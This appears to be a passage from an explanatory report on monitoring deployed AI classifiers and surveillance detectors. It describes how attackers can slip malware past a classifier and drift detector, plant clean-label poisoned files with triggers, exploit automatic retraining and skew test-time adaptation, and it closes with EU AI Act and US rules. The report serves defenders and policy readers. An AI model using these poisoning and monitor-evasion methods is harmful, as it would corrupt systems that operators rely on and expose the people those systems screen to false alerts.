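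Yang and colleagues used Windows programs and Android apps to test whether an attacker could get malware past both a classifier and a drift detector. In their scenario, the detector picks the 500 files from a month that look least familiar, and human analysts inspect them. The attacker succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file harmless and the detector leaves it out of the 500. The attacker knows 10% of the training data and builds stand-in models to design the attack.

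Attacks on the classifier alone succeeded 78–79% of the time with the smallest changes to the Windows files and 96–100% of the time with the largest. After Yang and colleagues added CADE, very large changes could reduce the overall success rate because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. The other detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the decision boundary. A file unlike the training data can still be far from that boundary, so some attacks that CADE detected worked better against Transcendent.

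They also poisoned the training data with harmless, correctly labelled files containing a trigger. Using 100 poisoned Windows files, less than 0.5% of the original training set, gave success rates of 87–100% against the classifier alone. But adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and detector together. CADE's network has to keep similar files far enough apart to rebuild each one, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless category. With many poisoned files, the network learned to place files with the trigger further from the centre, where they looked unfamiliar.

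This protection depended on the network. In one attack on a small version, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance from the harmless centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger version, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. An operator therefore can't rely on extra poisoned files making an attack easier to detect.

The experiment made malware look harmless, so it doesn't show how well the reverse attack would work. It does show how monitoring can help poisoned files get into the training data. In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the operator retrains the models on the files that look least familiar. An attacker could therefore benefit from making poisoned files look strange, so that the drift detector selects them. Analysts check the labels, but in a clean-label attack the labels are correct. Yang and colleagues simplify the problem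 by assuming that every added file is poisoned, whereas in practice many would be genuine new files.

### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining as soon as a drift detector raises an alarm can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a retrained model has few examples of the new conditions, and that during a gradual change it may have to start again before it has learned them properly.

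Suppose a school changes its uniform over ten days. The old model raises 150 false alerts a day during the change. A newly retrained model raises 300 a day until it has three days of stable data.

| Response | During the ten days | Next three days | Total false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every day | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| Wait, then retrain once | 1,500 | 900 | 2,400 |

With these invented figures, waiting prevents 1,500 false alerts. If the retrained model learned faster, the result could be the opposite.

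Someone who wanted to discredit the system could exploit automatic retraining by repeatedly staging odd but harmless scenes in front of a camera. The scenes would keep setting off the drift detector, and each retraining could make the model lose some of what it had learned. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* treats repeated retraining as a risk when old conditions return, such as the same poor light every winter. A system that kept several tested versions could switch back to an earlier one instead. If the operator suspects poisoning, switching back is also safer than retraining on the newest data, which may be poisoned.

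### Models that adapt to each batch of pictures

Some models adjust themselves to the unlabeled pictures they receive in use, a method called test-time adaptation. This can help a detector work in fog or with a new camera, but it also lets one person's pictures affect how another's are classified.

In a simple form of adaptation, the detector compares each picture with the others in the same batch. Suppose it raises an alarm when a picture scores at least 3 points above the batch average. The average is normally 2, so the boundary is 5, and a student whose picture scores 4.7 is not flagged. An attacker then gets two altered pictures, each scoring −8, into the student's batch of 20. If the other 18 still average 2, the new average is (18 × 2 − 2 × 8) / 20 = 1. The boundary falls to 4, and the detector flags the student even though the student's picture hasn't changed.

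*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that altering some of the inputs used for an update can change the predictions for other inputs in the same batch. Ordinary attacks with altered inputs can't do this. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a few poisoned inputs substantially reduced the accuracy of adapting models. One of the attacks was designed on a stand-in model and worked against several adaptation methods.

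Such an attack could be very hard to trace. In the simple example, the boundary returns to 5 with the next batch and the model file never changes, so a nightly test on the reference set would show nothing wrong. To investigate, the operator would need every picture in the batch, not only the one that set off the alarm. A vendor could avoid the problem by adapting the model only after staff have checked the new pictures, but the model would then adjust to fog more slowly.

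### Missing labels and feedback loops

The operator of a weapon detector quickly gets labels for false alarms because reviewers check the alerts. Nobody normally reviews the other 999,900 or so sightings, so a missed gun may never be labeled. For plate readers, the label may be missing even after an alert, as it was for most confirmed matches in Los Angeles, and a "suspicious" travel history may have no correct label.

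Late labels delay error-based monitoring. If labels identifying false alerts arrived only after 30 days, the group attack would produce nearly 3,000 extra false alerts before the error count began to rise. The total number of alerts would rise on the first day, so there is good reason to monitor both counts.

Reviewers' decisions can also affect the model if the vendor uses them for training. Suppreviewers in the invented network approve 4 of the 100 false alerts and all 1.8 real ones each day. If the vendor trains on every approved alert as an example of a threat, about 69% of the new "threat" examples (4 / 5.8) show something harmless. The retrained detector may then flag more objects like those, and if reviewers approve some of them, the next version may learn the same mistake.

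*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this kind of feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later receives. The 96 correctly dismissed alerts in the example have the opposite effect, so the total number of false alarms need not grow. The danger is greatest for objects that reviewers often mistake for weapons. If reviewers tend to confirm alerts about students holding clarinets, each round of training could make the model more likely to flag such students.

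An attacker could strengthen the loop by staging scenes that reviewers are likely to label wrongly. The vendor could weaken it by labelling each picture with what officers found, such as the bag of crisps at Kenwood High School, regardless of what the first reviewers decided. Adding random, independently checked pictures that caused no alert would also make the training data less dependent on the model's earlier alerts.

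### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has rules on most of these problems for systems it classes as high-risk, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires human oversight. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* points out that having a person involved doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy and security, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and altered inputs. Developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

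Developers must also declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 15 doesn't itself specify the measure, so a vendor could promise 99.9% accuracy in the invented network and keep that promise with 1,000 false alerts a day instead of 100. A promise about the number of false alerts would protect people much better.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of law enforcement and road traffic control. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts or medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems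 by 2 September 2027.

Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though they don't have to guarantee a particular level. The Act's bans have applied in most cases since February 2025. One prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

#### Which systems count as high-risk?

Many of the systems that cause false alarms may never fall under Articles 14 and 15. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and draft examples for law enforcement suggest the following classification.

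| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Plate reader that looks for particular vehicles | No |
| Software that detects weapons or unusual movements without identifying people | No |
| Face recognition with surveillance cameras in a metro station | Yes |
| Watchlist check at an event gate where people knowingly face the scanner | Not as remote face recognition |
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Only if a member state has designated the operator as critical |
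| Traffic analysis that doesn't directly change the signals | No |

These guidelines are not binding, but market authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). If the final version keeps the same examples, a European police force could use a weapon detector without having to meet the Act's requirements on poisoning. A school probably could too, since the education uses in the draft concern admissions, grades and behaviour during tests.

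Software that picks out drivers by their travel history is harder to classify. The Commission exempts plate readers because they focus on vehicles, but warns that reconstructing people's journeys from the data can create surveillance risks. It also classes as high-risk some software that identifies possible suspects from their behaviour. A system that rated individual drivers as suspicious would be more like that software than like an ordinary plate reader.

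#### Guidance in the United States

A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires continuous monitoring by federal agencies. It doesn't cover city police forces or school districts, which run most of the systems described here. NIST's catalogue of attacks offers advice on poisoning, but the advice isn't binding.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. The unsolved problems they list include detecting drift, keeping logs across scattered equipment and recording feedback loops between people and AI. They focus on generative AI, so their findings apply more directly to a vision-language model that describes camera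 footage than to a plate reader.
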